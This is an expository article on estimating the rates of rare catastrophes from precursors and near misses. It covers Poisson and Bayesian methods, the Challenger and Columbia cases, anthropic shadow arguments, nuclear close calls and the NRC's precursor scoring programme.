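# Estimating the rate of unobserved catastrophes from precursors and near misses

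## What precursors are and why they are used

Precursor analysis is a way to estimate the rate of a catastrophe, meaning a severe outcome that has been seen rarely or never, by studying more common events that could have led to it. A precursor is an observed event or condition that would have ended in the catastrophe if certain other failures had also occurred. Examples include an airliner that descends too early and just clears a mountain, and a relief valve that sticks open in a reactor whose other safety systems still work. Aviation, aerospace, nuclear power and the chemical industry have done this work the longest, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), the record of an American workshop on the subject. Accidents in these industries can be very severe but are also very infrequent, so there are few to count.

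### The problem of a zero count

The obvious way to estimate a rate is to divide the number of events by the exposure, which is the amount of operation observed, measured in units such as reactor-years, flights, train miles or surgical operations. This gives zero for a catastrophe that has never happened, and zero is nearly always too low. Quigley, Bedford and Walls, in *Estimating Rate of Occurrence of Rare Events with Empirical Bayes*, give the example of an event that occurs on average once in 20 years. The probability of seeing no such event in ten years is 0.6, and the estimate will then be zero. If the event occurs in the eleventh year, the estimate jumps to 0.091 a year, almost double the true rate of 0.05.

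A clean record does support an upper limit. Suppose that catastrophes follow a Poisson process, which means that they occur independently of one another at a constant average rate λ. The probability of seeing n of them in exposure T is then (λT)ⁿ × exp(−λT) / n!, and for n = 0 this reduces to exp(−λT). The limit is the rate at which a clean record would have been a 1-in-20 piece of luck:

exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/T.

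If the true rate were higher than 3/T, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no events in a period T. Statisticians therefore call 3/T the 95% upper confidence limit, and this is known as the rule of three. The rule also applies to separate trials, where no events in n independent trials gives a limit of about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended it to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a disaster can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 3%.

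The 95% is how often the method gives a limit above the true rate. A probability for the rate itself requires a prior, a statement of how plausible each rate was before the data came in. If every rate was equally plausible, the 95% limit is again 3/T, but an engineer with good reason to expect a safe system would get a lower limit. Both approaches assume stationarity, meaning that the rate did not change while the data were collected and will not change during the forecast period. If a fleet has been redesigned, the miles it drove beforehand may be of little use for estimating its current rate.

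The British railway data that Quigley and colleagues used illustrate how much exposure is needed to show that an event is rare. The national risk model distinguished 59 types of passenger-train derailment. Over six years the railway recorded 66 of these events, an average of 0.66 per billion miles for each type, and 54% of the types did not occur at all. Some types had an exposure of 257 million train miles a year, or 1.54 billion over the whole period. If one of these types had no recorded derailments, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 2 per billion miles, three times the average for all types. Showing that it happens less than once in 10 billion miles, a hypothetical stricter target, would take 30 billion miles without a derailment of that type, or 117 years at the same level of traffic. A single such derailment in that time would raise the limit from 3/T to about 4.7/T,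 where T is the number of miles travelled, and increase the time needed to roughly 185 years.

Quigley and colleagues handled derailment types with no recorded events by pooling data from all 59 types. They estimated how the rates varied across the types, then took a weighted average of each type's own rate and the pool's average rate. For a type with no events in 1.54 billion miles, its own rate of zero gets a weight of 0.72 and the pool's average gets 0.28, which gives an estimate of about 0.2 per billion miles. This method needs data on related types of event, which may not exist for a new kind of catastrophe. The extra information then has to come from elsewhere, and analysts using precursor methods look for it earlier in the chain of events that leads to the catastrophe.

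### Pathways, barriers and near misses

In an example with invented numbers, the residents of a block of flats take 30,000 baths a year, and in 1 bath out of 1,000 someone forgets that the tap is running. Each tub has an overflow opening near the rim, and each bathroom floor has a drain. If both fail, water comes through the ceiling of the flat below, which is the catastrophe in this example.

The forgotten tap is the initiating event, the disturbance that starts the trouble and requires the protections to work. The overflow opening and the floor drain are barriers, since either can stop the flood. A pathway is one complete chain of events from normal operation to the catastrophe: the tap is forgotten, the overflow and the floor drain are both blocked, and the ceiling is ruined. Exposure can be measured in baths or years, provided the analyst uses the same unit throughout.

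Precursors differ in how close they come to causing harm. If a resident finds a bathtub's overflow opening clogged with hair while no water is running, the clog is a precursor, because a forgotten tap and a blocked floor drain would then be enough to cause a flood. A near miss is a precursor in which the harmful sequence began but a barrier or luck stopped it. Examples are a tub that overflows while the floor drain carries the water away, and a tub that would have overflowed if a neighbour had not happened to knock.

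Safety writers do not all define these terms the same way. William Corcoran, a consultant who spoke at the National Academy of Engineering workshop, defined a precursor as a situation with "some, but not all, of the ingredients" of a worse one. The academy's *A Note on Definitions* (2004), written for the same participants, suggested keeping "near miss" for an almost complete progression, in which one more event would have caused the accident. By that definition, the forgotten tap whose water drains through the overflow would be only a precursor, because two barriers still stood between the water and the flat below. These differences affect counts, because a looser definition includes more events from the same building.

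### From precursor rate to catastrophe rate

The basic idea fits on one line:

catastrophe rate = precursor rate × conditional catastrophe probability.

The conditional catastrophe probability, written p, is the chance that a given precursor ends in the catastrophe. In the flats, forgotten taps occur 30 times a year. If the overflow fails 1 time in 20 and the floor drain 1 time in 50, and the failures are independent, p is 1/20 × 1/50, or 1 in 1,000. The flood rate is then 30 × 0.001 = 0.03 a year, or one flood in about 33 years. A manager with ten years of records would have a 74% chance of having seen no flood, and in that case the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.3 a year, ten times the true rate. The same records would include about 300 forgotten taps, enough to estimate their rate to within about 6%.

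An analyst can also count events further along the pathway. Forgotten taps with a blocked overflow happen only 1.5 times a year, and for these p is 1 in 50, so the estimated rate is still 0.03 a year. Ten years of records yield only about 15 such events, which makes the count much rougher, but the analyst has only one barrier's failure probability left to estimate. In general, precursors closer to the catastrophe are rarer, so their rate is less certain, but less of the pathway remains to be accounted for. If several distinct pathways lead to the same catastrophe, the analyst adds their rates, and the total omits any pathway nobody has thought of.

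The least reliable part of the calculation is p. Suppose both drains in the flats empty into one waste pipe, and a clog in that pipe disables them together on 1 occasion in 200, in addition to their separate failures. Then p rises from 0.001 to about 0.006, and the flood comes every five or six years instead of every 33. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. When several barriers can fail for one shared reason, multiplying their separate failure probabilities understates the chance that they all fail. Counting more forgotten taps that ended harmlessly would not supply p either. That takes information from outside the tally, and there are four main ways to get it.

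In probabilistic risk analysis, engineers build a model of the system. They break the installation into components, list the combinations of failures that lead to the catastrophe, and calculate how likely the remaining failures are once the precursor has occurred. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies this method to reactor events in a programme that followed a critical review in 1978 and the Three Mile Island accident, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). The result depends on the accuracy of the model, and a model that left out the shared waste pipe would give 0.001. The National Academy of Engineering notes that precursor records can expose such a mistake. If two failures that the modellers assumed were independent are in fact linked, precursors that involve both will occur more often than predicted.

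An insurer might apply a **fixed ratio from past data**, such as one ruined ceiling for every 500 forgotten taps in other buildings. The insurer doesn't need a model of the drains, but the new building has to resemble the old ones. Many such ratios rest on the assumption that only chance separates a near accident from an accident. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, traces this assumption to Heinrich's 1931 work on industrial accidents.

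Statisticians can estimate the rate of a catastrophe by extrapolating from how close past events came to it. If someone has recorded how high the water rose each time, a statistician can extend the upper tail of the distribution of heights to the level that would damage the ceiling. Traffic researchers do something similar with the number of seconds that separate two road users from a collision. This method assumes that extreme cases follow the same pattern as moderate ones.

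**Staged sampling** requires a simulation, or a system that can be rerun from a chosen state. Direct simulation of the flats would produce about one flood per million baths. It takes less computation to simulate until some taps have been forgotten, restart many runs from those states to see what fraction get past the overflow, restart again from there, and multiply the fractions. Each fraction is large enough to measure with a modest number of runs, but the estimate applies to the real building only if the simulation represents it accurately.

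Using a cautious estimate at each step can also distort the product. Suppose an analyst tests each drain 100 times without a failure and uses the rule-of-three limit of 3% as the failure probability for both. The product is 0.09%, but if both drains really failed 3% of the time, the probability of seeing no failures in either set of tests would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. The combined figure is therefore far more pessimistic than the stated 95% confidence level implies. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises this objection to using the rule inside larger calculations.

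### Learning from precursors and estimating with them

People collect precursors to identify hazards and to estimate how often catastrophes will occur. Only the second purpose requires p, the probability that a precursor becomes a catastrophe. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514, inbound to Dulles Airport near Washington, misunderstood the approach instructions, descended too early and flew into a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread a similar situation and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, which alerted its own pilots, but according to the National Academy of Engineering, no mechanism existed for passing the warning to other airlines. That one near miss was enough to identify the hazard, but not to estimate how many flights a year would end in such a crash.

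The case led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 with money from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, controllers and mechanics report incidents voluntarily and in confidence, and in return receive limited immunity from penalties. Tamuz describes how analysts noticed from such reports that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. The analysts found this hazard before several accidents attributed to wake turbulence, but their findings did not reach the right officials at the FAA, which acted only after the accidents.

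The same reports are a poor basis for estimating a rate. The FAA generally advises against using them to determine distributions or trends, because they cover only a portion of similar events and nobody investigates most of them for accuracy. Whether a pilot files a report depends on awareness of the system, motivation and how serious the incident seemed. If a publicity campaign doubled the number of reports, the formula above would double the estimated accident rate even if the number of actual incidents stayed the same. The reports would still be useful for learning about hazards, since a hazard is worth fixing whether 10% or 60% of the crews who met it reported it. An estimate requires a known share of events reported, or at least a stable share if it is only meant to show a trend.

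Learning and estimation also call for different thresholds. A scheme meant for learning benefits from accepting reports that fit no category. The National Academy of Engineering points out that a strict definition can exclude risky events that nobody anticipated. Accepting such reports also brings many false alarms. For estimation, the definition must stay the same, or the count will change whenever the reporting form does. A precise definition may be impossible to write for new technologies and for systems without a quantitative risk analysis.

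Learning from precursors can also fail when people take harmless outcomes as proof of safety. Foam from the external tank struck the space shuttle on 65 of the 79 missions for which photographs existed. The board that investigated the loss of *Columbia* in 2003 concluded that repeated strikes without an accident had led NASA to treat them as part of normal operation. By the rule of three, 65 harmless strikes could rule out only a chance of disaster above about 1 in 22 per strike. Ten years before the accident, the risk analysts Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck modelled how loose foam could lead to burn-through on re-entry and found this likely enough to deserve attention.

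## What near-miss counts can and cannot show

In a simple probability model, a count of near misses, such as the shuttle's foam strikes, gives no information by itself about the rate of the catastrophe, so it justifies neither confidence nor alarm. The count becomes useful once an analyst knows something from another source about p, the conditional probability that a near miss turns into a catastrophe.

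### Two independent counts

Suppose that precursors follow a Poisson process with rate r, and that each one ends in catastrophe with probability p, independently of the others. The rest are near misses. Over an exposure of T years, the probability of exactly c catastrophes and m near misses is the Poisson probability of c + m precursors, multiplied by the binomial probability that c of them end in catastrophe:

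exp(−rT) × (rT)ᶜ⁺ᵐ / (c + m)! × (c + m)! / (c! m!) × pᶜ(1 − p)ᵐ.

The two (c + m)! terms cancel. Because rp and r(1 − p) add up to r, the rest separates into two parts:

[exp(−rpT) × (rpT)ᶜ / c!] × [exp(−r(1 − p)T) × (r(1 − p)T)ᵐ / m!].

Each bracket is a Poisson probability. Catastrophes arrive at rate rp, and near misses arrive at rate r(1 − p). The two counts are independent, so if r and p are fixed, a year with many near misses is no more likely to include a catastrophe than a year with few.

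Now suppose the analyst knows neither r nor p and wants to infer the catastrophe rate, λ = rp. The near-miss count m appears only in the bracket that depends on the near-miss rate, μ = r(1 − p). Knowing μ puts no limit on λ, because setting r = λ + μ and p = λ/(λ + μ) gives any pair of positive rates. For example, suppose two systems each have 0.04 near misses a year, but 1 precursor in 401 ends in catastrophe in the first system and 1 in 41 in the second. Their catastrophe rates are then 0.0001 and 0.001 a year. The second system is ten times as dangerous, but the two near-miss records will look alike however long anyone watches. Only the catastrophe count can distinguish the systems, and it does so slowly. Over 1,000 years, the first has a 90% chance of no catastrophes and the second has a 37% chance.

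If other evidence establishes p, the probability that a precursor becomes a catastrophe, then the catastrophe rate λ can be calculated from the near-miss rate μ: λ = μ × p/(1 − p). For example, if engineers have established that p is 1%, then 40 near misses in 1,000 years imply a catastrophe rate of about 0.0004 a year, with a standard error of about 16%, even though nobody has seen a catastrophe.

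### Forty near misses and no catastrophe

Usually the analyst has only an upper limit on p, and the source of that limit matters. Suppose 100 similar installations have each run for ten years, a total of 1,000 unit-years, with 40 near misses and no catastrophe. The rule of three, applied to the absence of catastrophes alone, gives an upper limit of 0.0030 catastrophes per unit-year with 95% confidence.

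The analyst might hope to do better by putting separate limits on r and p and multiplying them. If each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is no more than 5%. For r, the limit is the rate at which 40 or fewer precursors would have been a 1-in-40 piece of luck, which is 0.0545 a year. For p, it is the value at which 40 precursors in a row would have had a 1-in-40 chance of ending harmlessly. That means solving (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.088. The product is

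0.0545 × 0.088 = 0.0048,

which is 60% higher than the direct limit.

The near misses have not helped because their number cancels. With m near misses, the estimate of r is about m/T and the limit on p is about 3.7/m, so the product is about 3.7/T whatever m is. Ten times as many near misses would lower the limit only to 0.0041, and no number of them would lower it below 0.0037. Part of the excess over 0.0030 comes from multiplying two upper limits, which is conservative, and a better formula could remove that part. No formula could get below 0.0030 without adding an assumption about r or p, because the near-miss bracket contains no information about λ.

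Barrier tests can. Suppose that engineers have recreated the precursor 200 times, independently of the operating record, and that the last barrier worked every time. The limit on p falls to 0.018, and the product becomes

0.0545 × 0.018 = 0.0010,

a third of the direct limit. As few as 66 successful tests would have been enough to improve on 0.0030. Pooling the 200 tests with the 40 real precursors lowers the limit slightly further, to 0.0008.

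All of this improvement depends on the tests stressing the barrier as much as real precursors do. Pouring clean water down a bathroom drain 200 times shows little about how well the drain works when a clog in the shared waste pipe has made the bath overflow. If real precursors tend to come with smoke, a power cut or an exhausted crew, and the tests do not, the tests measure something other than the probability that the barrier fails in a real precursor.

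The limit on r also assumes that the analyst fixed the 1,000 unit-years in advance. A company that reviews its record every month and publishes when the figure looks good will be wrong more than 2.5% of the time. Statisticians can guard against this with a sequential bound, which stays valid however often the company checks its record. For each candidate value of r, the analyst tracks how many times more likely the record is under a distribution of rival values, chosen beforehand, than under the candidate. If the candidate is the true rate, the probability that this ratio ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, so the analyst can discard any candidate whose ratio reaches 40. If the rival values follow an exponential distribution with mean 0.04, the limit on r in the example rises from 0.0545 to 0.065, and the limit on the catastrophe rate rises from 0.0010 to 0.0012. These increases are modest,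 and they let the analyst stop at any time. The sequential bound covers only r, so the limit on p still has to come from the barrier tests.

### Pathways that leave no recorded precursor

Some catastrophes begin without any event that the reporting scheme would catch. If their rate is u, the total catastrophe rate is rp + u. The near misses and barrier tests provide no evidence about u. The only relevant evidence is that no catastrophe of any kind occurred in 1,000 unit-years, which limits the total rate to 0.0030 per unit-year. A system with a perfect last barrier and a u of 0.0029 would be consistent with all 40 near misses, all 200 tests and the absence of catastrophes.

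The figure of 0.0010 therefore applies only to the recorded pathways. To apply it to the whole system, the analyst has to argue that the list of pathways is complete or that the missing ones contribute very little. Past catastrophes in similar systems can provide some evidence for this. If 20 such catastrophes had occurred, and all of them had begun with an event of the recorded kind, the share that begins in some other way would be at most 14%, with 95% confidence. The upper limit for the whole system would then be about 0.0012, with a combined confidence of 90%. If the catastrophe has never happened anywhere, this check is not possible, and the argument for completeness has to rest on engineering judgement.

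If analysts know what share of events on known pathways staff report, they can more easily correct for the unreported ones, but that share changes with management. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that Peter Madsen found NASA recorded and used near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of their projects. *Columbia* flew in a period of low reporting.

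### When one more near miss should raise the estimate

A Bayesian analyst can express outside knowledge of r and p as prior distributions. A convenient choice for r is the Gamma distribution with parameters a and b. Its mean is a/b, and it has the same effect as an earlier record of a precursors in b years. For p, the matching choice is the Beta distribution with parameters α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and it has the same effect as an earlier record of α + β precursors, α of which ended in catastrophe.

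Suppose that the priors are independent and that T years bring m near misses and no catastrophe. The distribution of r becomes Gamma(a + m, b + T), and that of p becomes Beta(α, β + m). They remain independent, so the expected catastrophe rate is the product of their means:

(a + m)/(b + T) × α/(α + β + m).

One more near miss in the same period multiplies this by

(a + m + 1)/(a + m) × (α + β + m)/(α + β + m + 1).

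The left fraction is above 1 because precursors now look more common, and the right fraction is below 1 because one more precursor has ended harmlessly. Their product exceeds 1 exactly when α + β > a. This condition doesn't depend on the count m, so if the first near miss raises an analyst's estimate, every later one will too.

For example, suppose a = 2 and p has a prior mean of 0.01. The table shows the factor by which near misses multiply the expected catastrophe rate, with exposure held fixed, for three strengths of prior knowledge about p.

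| α + β | After 1 near miss | After 40 | Limit for very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.49 | 15 | 50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

An analyst with α + β = 100 is fairly sure that p is close to 1%. One harmless outcome barely changes that, so nearly all of the effect is on r, and the estimate rises by half. With α + β = 1, the mean is still 1%, but most of the distribution's weight lies close to zero, with about a 2% chance that p is above 0.1. A single harmless outcome makes those high values much less plausible and halves the mean of p, which more than offsets the increase in r.

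The middle row is the Bayesian counterpart of the result about independent counts. When α + β equals a, the catastrophe rate and the near-miss rate are independent under the prior, so near misses do not change the estimate. In the other rows, the prior links the two rates, and near misses affect the estimate only through that link. If two analysts start with the same expected rate, but one uses the top row and the other the bottom row, their estimates will differ by a factor of about 29 after the same 40 near misses, and the near-miss count cannot be used to determine which of them is right.

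Analysts often fit the priors to data from related systems. The Gamma distribution that Quigley and colleagues fitted to 59 types of train derailment has a = 0.43. With a prior for r that vague, even slight knowledge of p makes each near miss raise the estimate. In *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis*, Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri (2014) proposed a hierarchical version for major industrial accidents, in which the prior's parameters have their own distributions and data from many sources help to determine them. In *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation*, Yang, Khan and Lye (2013) applied a method of this kind to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Their estimates responded more strongly to changes in the precursor data than those of a conventional Bayesian analysis. This can be an advantage if the precursors are informative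 about the accident rate, but it also means that the choice of method affects how much a given set of near misses changes the estimate.

### Weakness or resilience

People have long disagreed about whether a near miss reveals a weakness or demonstrates resilience. The condition α + β > a explains how both sides can reason correctly. An engineer who has a good estimate of p and is surprised that a precursor happened should be more worried afterwards. A manager who expected many precursors but had little idea whether the barriers would hold has some reason for relief. Their disagreement is about how much they knew beforehand, and they could make progress on it by comparing their evidence about the barriers.

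The space shuttle's O-rings show how relief after a near miss can be misplaced. A pair of these rubber rings sealed each joint between segments of the solid rocket boosters against hot gas. On several early flights, gas scorched or eroded a ring without causing a disaster. On 28 January 1986, *Challenger* launched at 36°F (2°C). Gas burned through a joint, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, reported later that year that rings had been damaged on all three earlier launches below 61°F (16°C) and on four of the 21 at that temperature or warmer.

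Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, described how NASA officials had used the damage as evidence of safety. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius. In tests, a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so the officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, and that erosion meant something was wrong that nobody understood.

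The safe flights gave little reason for confidence. At 95% confidence, seven damaged flights without a disaster rule out only a p above 35%, and all 24 safe flights together rule out only a risk above 12% per flight. Even these limits assume that p was the same on every flight. The cold launches were the relevant ones for *Challenger*, but their three harmless outcomes rule out only a p above 63%, and all three launches were warmer than the one on 28 January. Since p probably rose as the temperature fell, a safe flight after a warm launch was weak evidence about a launch near freezing. The officials' reading required p to be fixed but uncertain, so that each safe landing would reduce the uncertainty.

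Experiments suggest that people draw comfort from near misses even when they have no statistical reason to. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) describes experiments in which students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as competent after a near miss, when the mission survived by luck, as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different.

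Further studies tested whether near misses also change people's choices. Participants ran the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover, using estimates of possible wheel damage. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data, but only one group also read about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Its members felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Someone with a weak prior about p could justify taking more risk after a near miss by Bayesian updating. But these participants already had failure data, which corresponds to a large α + β, so the near misses gave them little reason to think failure less likely. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that people feel risk through quick association but work out statistical risk by following rules.

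The wording of a near-miss report can reduce the false comfort that near misses give. Dillon's *Close encounters* calls a near miss "resilient" if people remember it as a disaster avoided, and "vulnerable" if they remember it as a disaster that almost happened. People with a resilient near miss in mind prepare less for the next hazard than people who have heard of no near miss. Reports that emphasise the harm that nearly occurred counteract this, but according to AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, they only bring precautions back to about the level of people who have heard of none.

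People may behave differently in real storms than in experiments. Dillon also describes work by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter on two hurricanes of 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the needless evacuation played only a minor role in their decisions about whether to leave again.

The details of a near miss can be more informative than the number of near misses. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, restrict the term to good outcomes that depended on chance, and cite dozens of wells in the Gulf of Mexico where luck kept minor blowouts from leading to an explosion. If the luck was in the wind direction, for example, weather records would show how often the wind blows towards a source of ignition. This would give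 an estimate of p that does not depend on how many earlier blowouts ended well.

### Catastrophes that would leave no observers

A clean record raises another problem if the catastrophe would have killed everyone who might have recorded it, because nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species, however likely it was. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could observe. They argued that people who ignore it will underestimate the risk of catastrophes that can end all life. Max Tegmark and Bostrom had argued similarly in 2005 that if intelligent life takes billions of years to evolve, any observers will find that their planet has survived that long, even if most planets do not. On this view, a clean record is weak evidence of safety, because survivors would see one whether the risk was high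 or low.

Ćirković and his co-authors gave an example that closely resembles the near-miss case. Suppose that each generation faces a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and that life has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. A generation passes without extinction if there is no eruption (50%) or if there is one and life survives it (5%). Survivors will therefore typically find eruptions in 5/55, or 1 in 11, of past generations. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times the frequency in their geological record.

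Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this calculation but rejects the conclusion that survivors should multiply the frequency they observe by 5.5. The calculation assumes survival, so it never counts survival as evidence. Suppose the record covers 11 generations and contains one eruption, which life survived. Given survival, an eruption chance of 50% fits this record about 3.9 times as well as a chance of 1 in 11. But life is about 281 times as likely to last 11 generations if the chance is 1 in 11. The lower chance therefore fits the record and survival together 72 times as well. One head in 11 flips of a coin would give the same ratio, and the best estimate is the observed frequency.

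The dispute is about whether survivors may use the bracket for catastrophes above. With no catastrophes, that bracket reduces to exp(−rpT), the probability that none occurs. Thomas keeps both brackets, while the correction for observation selection that Ćirković and his co-authors suggest drops this term and keeps only the bracket for near misses.

Survivorship bias makes dropping the term look reasonable. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none has died of a heart attack is no evidence about the diet. But if the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for it. To decide which case is closer to ours, Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and whose own existence never depended on it. The Martian should clearly treat Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal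 eruptions are rare. A human with the same geological record has the same evidence, except that the human knows "I am the human" and the Martian knows "I am the Martian". Thomas sees no reason why that difference should bear on eruptions.

The weakest premise in this argument concerns the number of observers. Extinction reduces the number of people who will ever live, and some philosophers think this should affect how people reason from their own existence. On some versions of that view, the usual rule of matching expectations to known chances fails when an event affects how many observers there are. Thomas replies that ordinary reasoning about a coin flip should not depend on how many people the flip will eventually bring into existence, but expects this step to remain controversial. I find the reply persuasive for the eruption model, because the alternative would mean that the human and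 the Martian should draw different conclusions from the same rocks.

The same disagreement affects estimates of how long humanity is likely to last. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall calculated in 2019 that our species was a million times more likely to survive its roughly 200,000 years if the natural extinction rate is 1 in 100 million a year than if it is 1 in 14,000. But they worried that a species might need a long time to develop observers who can study its past. If it needed the full 200,000 years, their corrected calculation would support every extinction rate equally. Thomas answers that the correction assumes humans survived long enough to become observers, which is itself strong evidence of a low rate. Including that evidence restores the original result.

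Nuclear war is a less extreme case, because many people would probably survive it. A contributor to the forum discussion *Nuclear war anthropics* accepts that this makes observation selection a less appealing explanation for the clean record. The strength of the selection effect depends on how many people would survive. Suppose that the risk had been high enough to make a nuclear war 90% likely by now, and that we weight each possible history by the number of people alive in it. If a war would leave half the population alive, only 18% of people across these histories would see a clean record, so seeing one would still be evidence against such a high risk. If a war would leave 1% alive, 92% would see a clean record, so seeing one would be almost no evidence against that risk.

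This problem only partly affects near-miss counts. Because the counts of near misses and catastrophes are independent, histories without a catastrophe contain near misses at the same rate, r(1 − p), as all histories do. Survivors therefore see a fair sample of near misses, even if their lack of catastrophes is no evidence about the catastrophe rate. To estimate that rate, they still need p. They cannot learn it from the fact that every precursor they know of ended harmlessly, since on the selection view they would have seen that anyway. There will also be very few near misses to count if p is close to 1, and none if every precursor is fatal.

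Estimates of the danger in nuclear close calls depend on whether survival counts as evidence. The same forum discussion quotes a speaker who would have put the chance of war at about 25% in many of the known incidents, and who noticed that the combined risk grows quickly. If eleven independent incidents each had a 25% chance of leading to war, all of them would end peacefully only 4% of the time. Someone who accepts survival as evidence should conclude that 25% was too high for most of them. The forum post *We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again is a fallacy* rejects that evidence, arguing that survivors see the past through "alive-tinted glasses". On that view, one can keep the 25% estimate and conclude that the world has been very lucky.

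The incidents also have to be precursors of the same catastrophe. *Introduction*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on near misses and early warnings, mentions 32 officially recognised "Broken Arrows", a Pentagon term for serious accidents with nuclear weapons, including losses and thefts. It also discusses Able Archer, a 1983 NATO war game that simulated a nuclear conflict with unsettling realism. A bomb lost at sea might have led to an accidental explosion or to theft, while a misread exercise might have led to war. A count that combined them could not be multiplied by a single p.

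Even if survival counts fully as evidence, the record without a nuclear war is short. The Soviet Union became the second country with nuclear weapons in 1949, and the 77 years since then without a nuclear war rule out, with 95% confidence, only a constant rate above 3.9% a year. Close calls could lower that limit if historians could estimate p from something other than the peaceful outcomes, such as records of how many further decisions a launch would have required after each false alarm.

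## How the nuclear regulator scores a single precursor

The NRC, which regulates American nuclear power plants, has estimated p for individual reactor events since 1979. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme looks for events that could have led to core damage, meaning overheating severe enough to damage the fuel. A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. Pumps supply the cooling water, and most need electricity, so many precursors are failures of the water or power supply.

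The method comes from the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, an early probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants. The Lewis Committee, which reviewed that study for the NRC in 1978, recommended applying the same kind of analysis to potentially significant precursors as they occurred. The NRC set up its precursor programme in the summer of 1979 (Sattison 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

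The Three Mile Island accident earlier that year had a precursor. On 24 September 1977, a pressure relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. Eighteen months later, a relief valve also stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the core suffered severe damage. The NRC now lists the Davis-Besse event with a score of 10⁻³, meaning a 1-in-1,000 chance of core damage.

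### From report to candidate

Federal regulations require plant operators to report every departure from the conditions of their licence and every failure or degradation of a safety function. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory read these licensee event reports and check them against a list of criteria. They keep a report if, for example, the reactor shut down and some control rods failed to insert, the plant lost its connection to the outside grid, or a safety system could not have worked. They can also keep a report of any other event that, in their experience, might have led to core damage.

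About 85% of reports drop out at this stage. An NRC analyst then examines the rest, and often needs only a simple calculation with pessimistic assumptions to show that an event falls below the threshold. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) records 165 reports in 2024. The first screening removed 141, and 9 of the remaining 24 were precursors. A tenth precursor, a failed diesel generator at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, came from an inspection finding because the plant had not filed an event report on it.

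### Initiating events and degraded conditions

If an initiating event disturbed the plant, such as an automatic shutdown or a loss of outside power, the analyst calculates a conditional core damage probability (CCDP), which is the probability of core damage given that event and the equipment failures that came with it. The CCDP is the value of p for that event.

Often nothing disturbed the plant, but a barrier was out of action for a while. The analyst then calculates the increase in core damage probability, written ΔCDP:

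ΔCDP = (core damage rate with the fault − normal core damage rate) × duration of the fault.

Duration can matter as much as severity. In May 2024, an operator at Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee closed the wrong valve while the duplicate cooling system was out for maintenance. Both systems were unavailable until the operator reopened the valve 4 minutes later. To produce a ΔCDP of one in a million in that time, the fault would have had to raise the core damage rate by 0.13 per year. The NRC did not count it as a precursor. By contrast, a diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania was out of action for 96 days, long enough for an increase of only 3.8 in a million per year to produce the same ΔCDP.

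The start of a fault is often uncertain. If a standby diesel fails its monthly test, engineers may conclude that it could not have worked at any time since its last successful test. Faults can also overlap. Suppose one of two diesels was unable to start for 15 days, and the other was under maintenance for 7 of them. The analyst separately scores the 8 days with one diesel unavailable and the 7 days with both unavailable, then adds the results.

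The analyst must also avoid counting routine maintenance twice, because the plant model already assumes that each diesel is unavailable 1.48% of the time. That is about 5 hours in 15 days, far less than the 7 days of maintenance in this example, so the maintenance needs separate treatment. The NRC's guidance gives 2.49 hours because it multiplies 1.48% by 7 days instead of 15, but the conclusion is the same.

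The programme counts a degraded condition as a precursor if its ΔCDP is at least 10⁻⁶. An event with a CCDP or ΔCDP of at least 10⁻³ is a significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress.

Some plants have a threshold above 10⁻⁶ for initiating events. The analyst calculates the CCDP for a permanent loss of the main feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor, and for a permanent loss of the condenser, which turns the used steam back into water. If the larger of the two exceeds 10⁻⁶, it becomes the plant's threshold. If a shutdown coincides with a degraded condition, the analyst calculates both the CCDP and the ΔCDP and uses the higher one.

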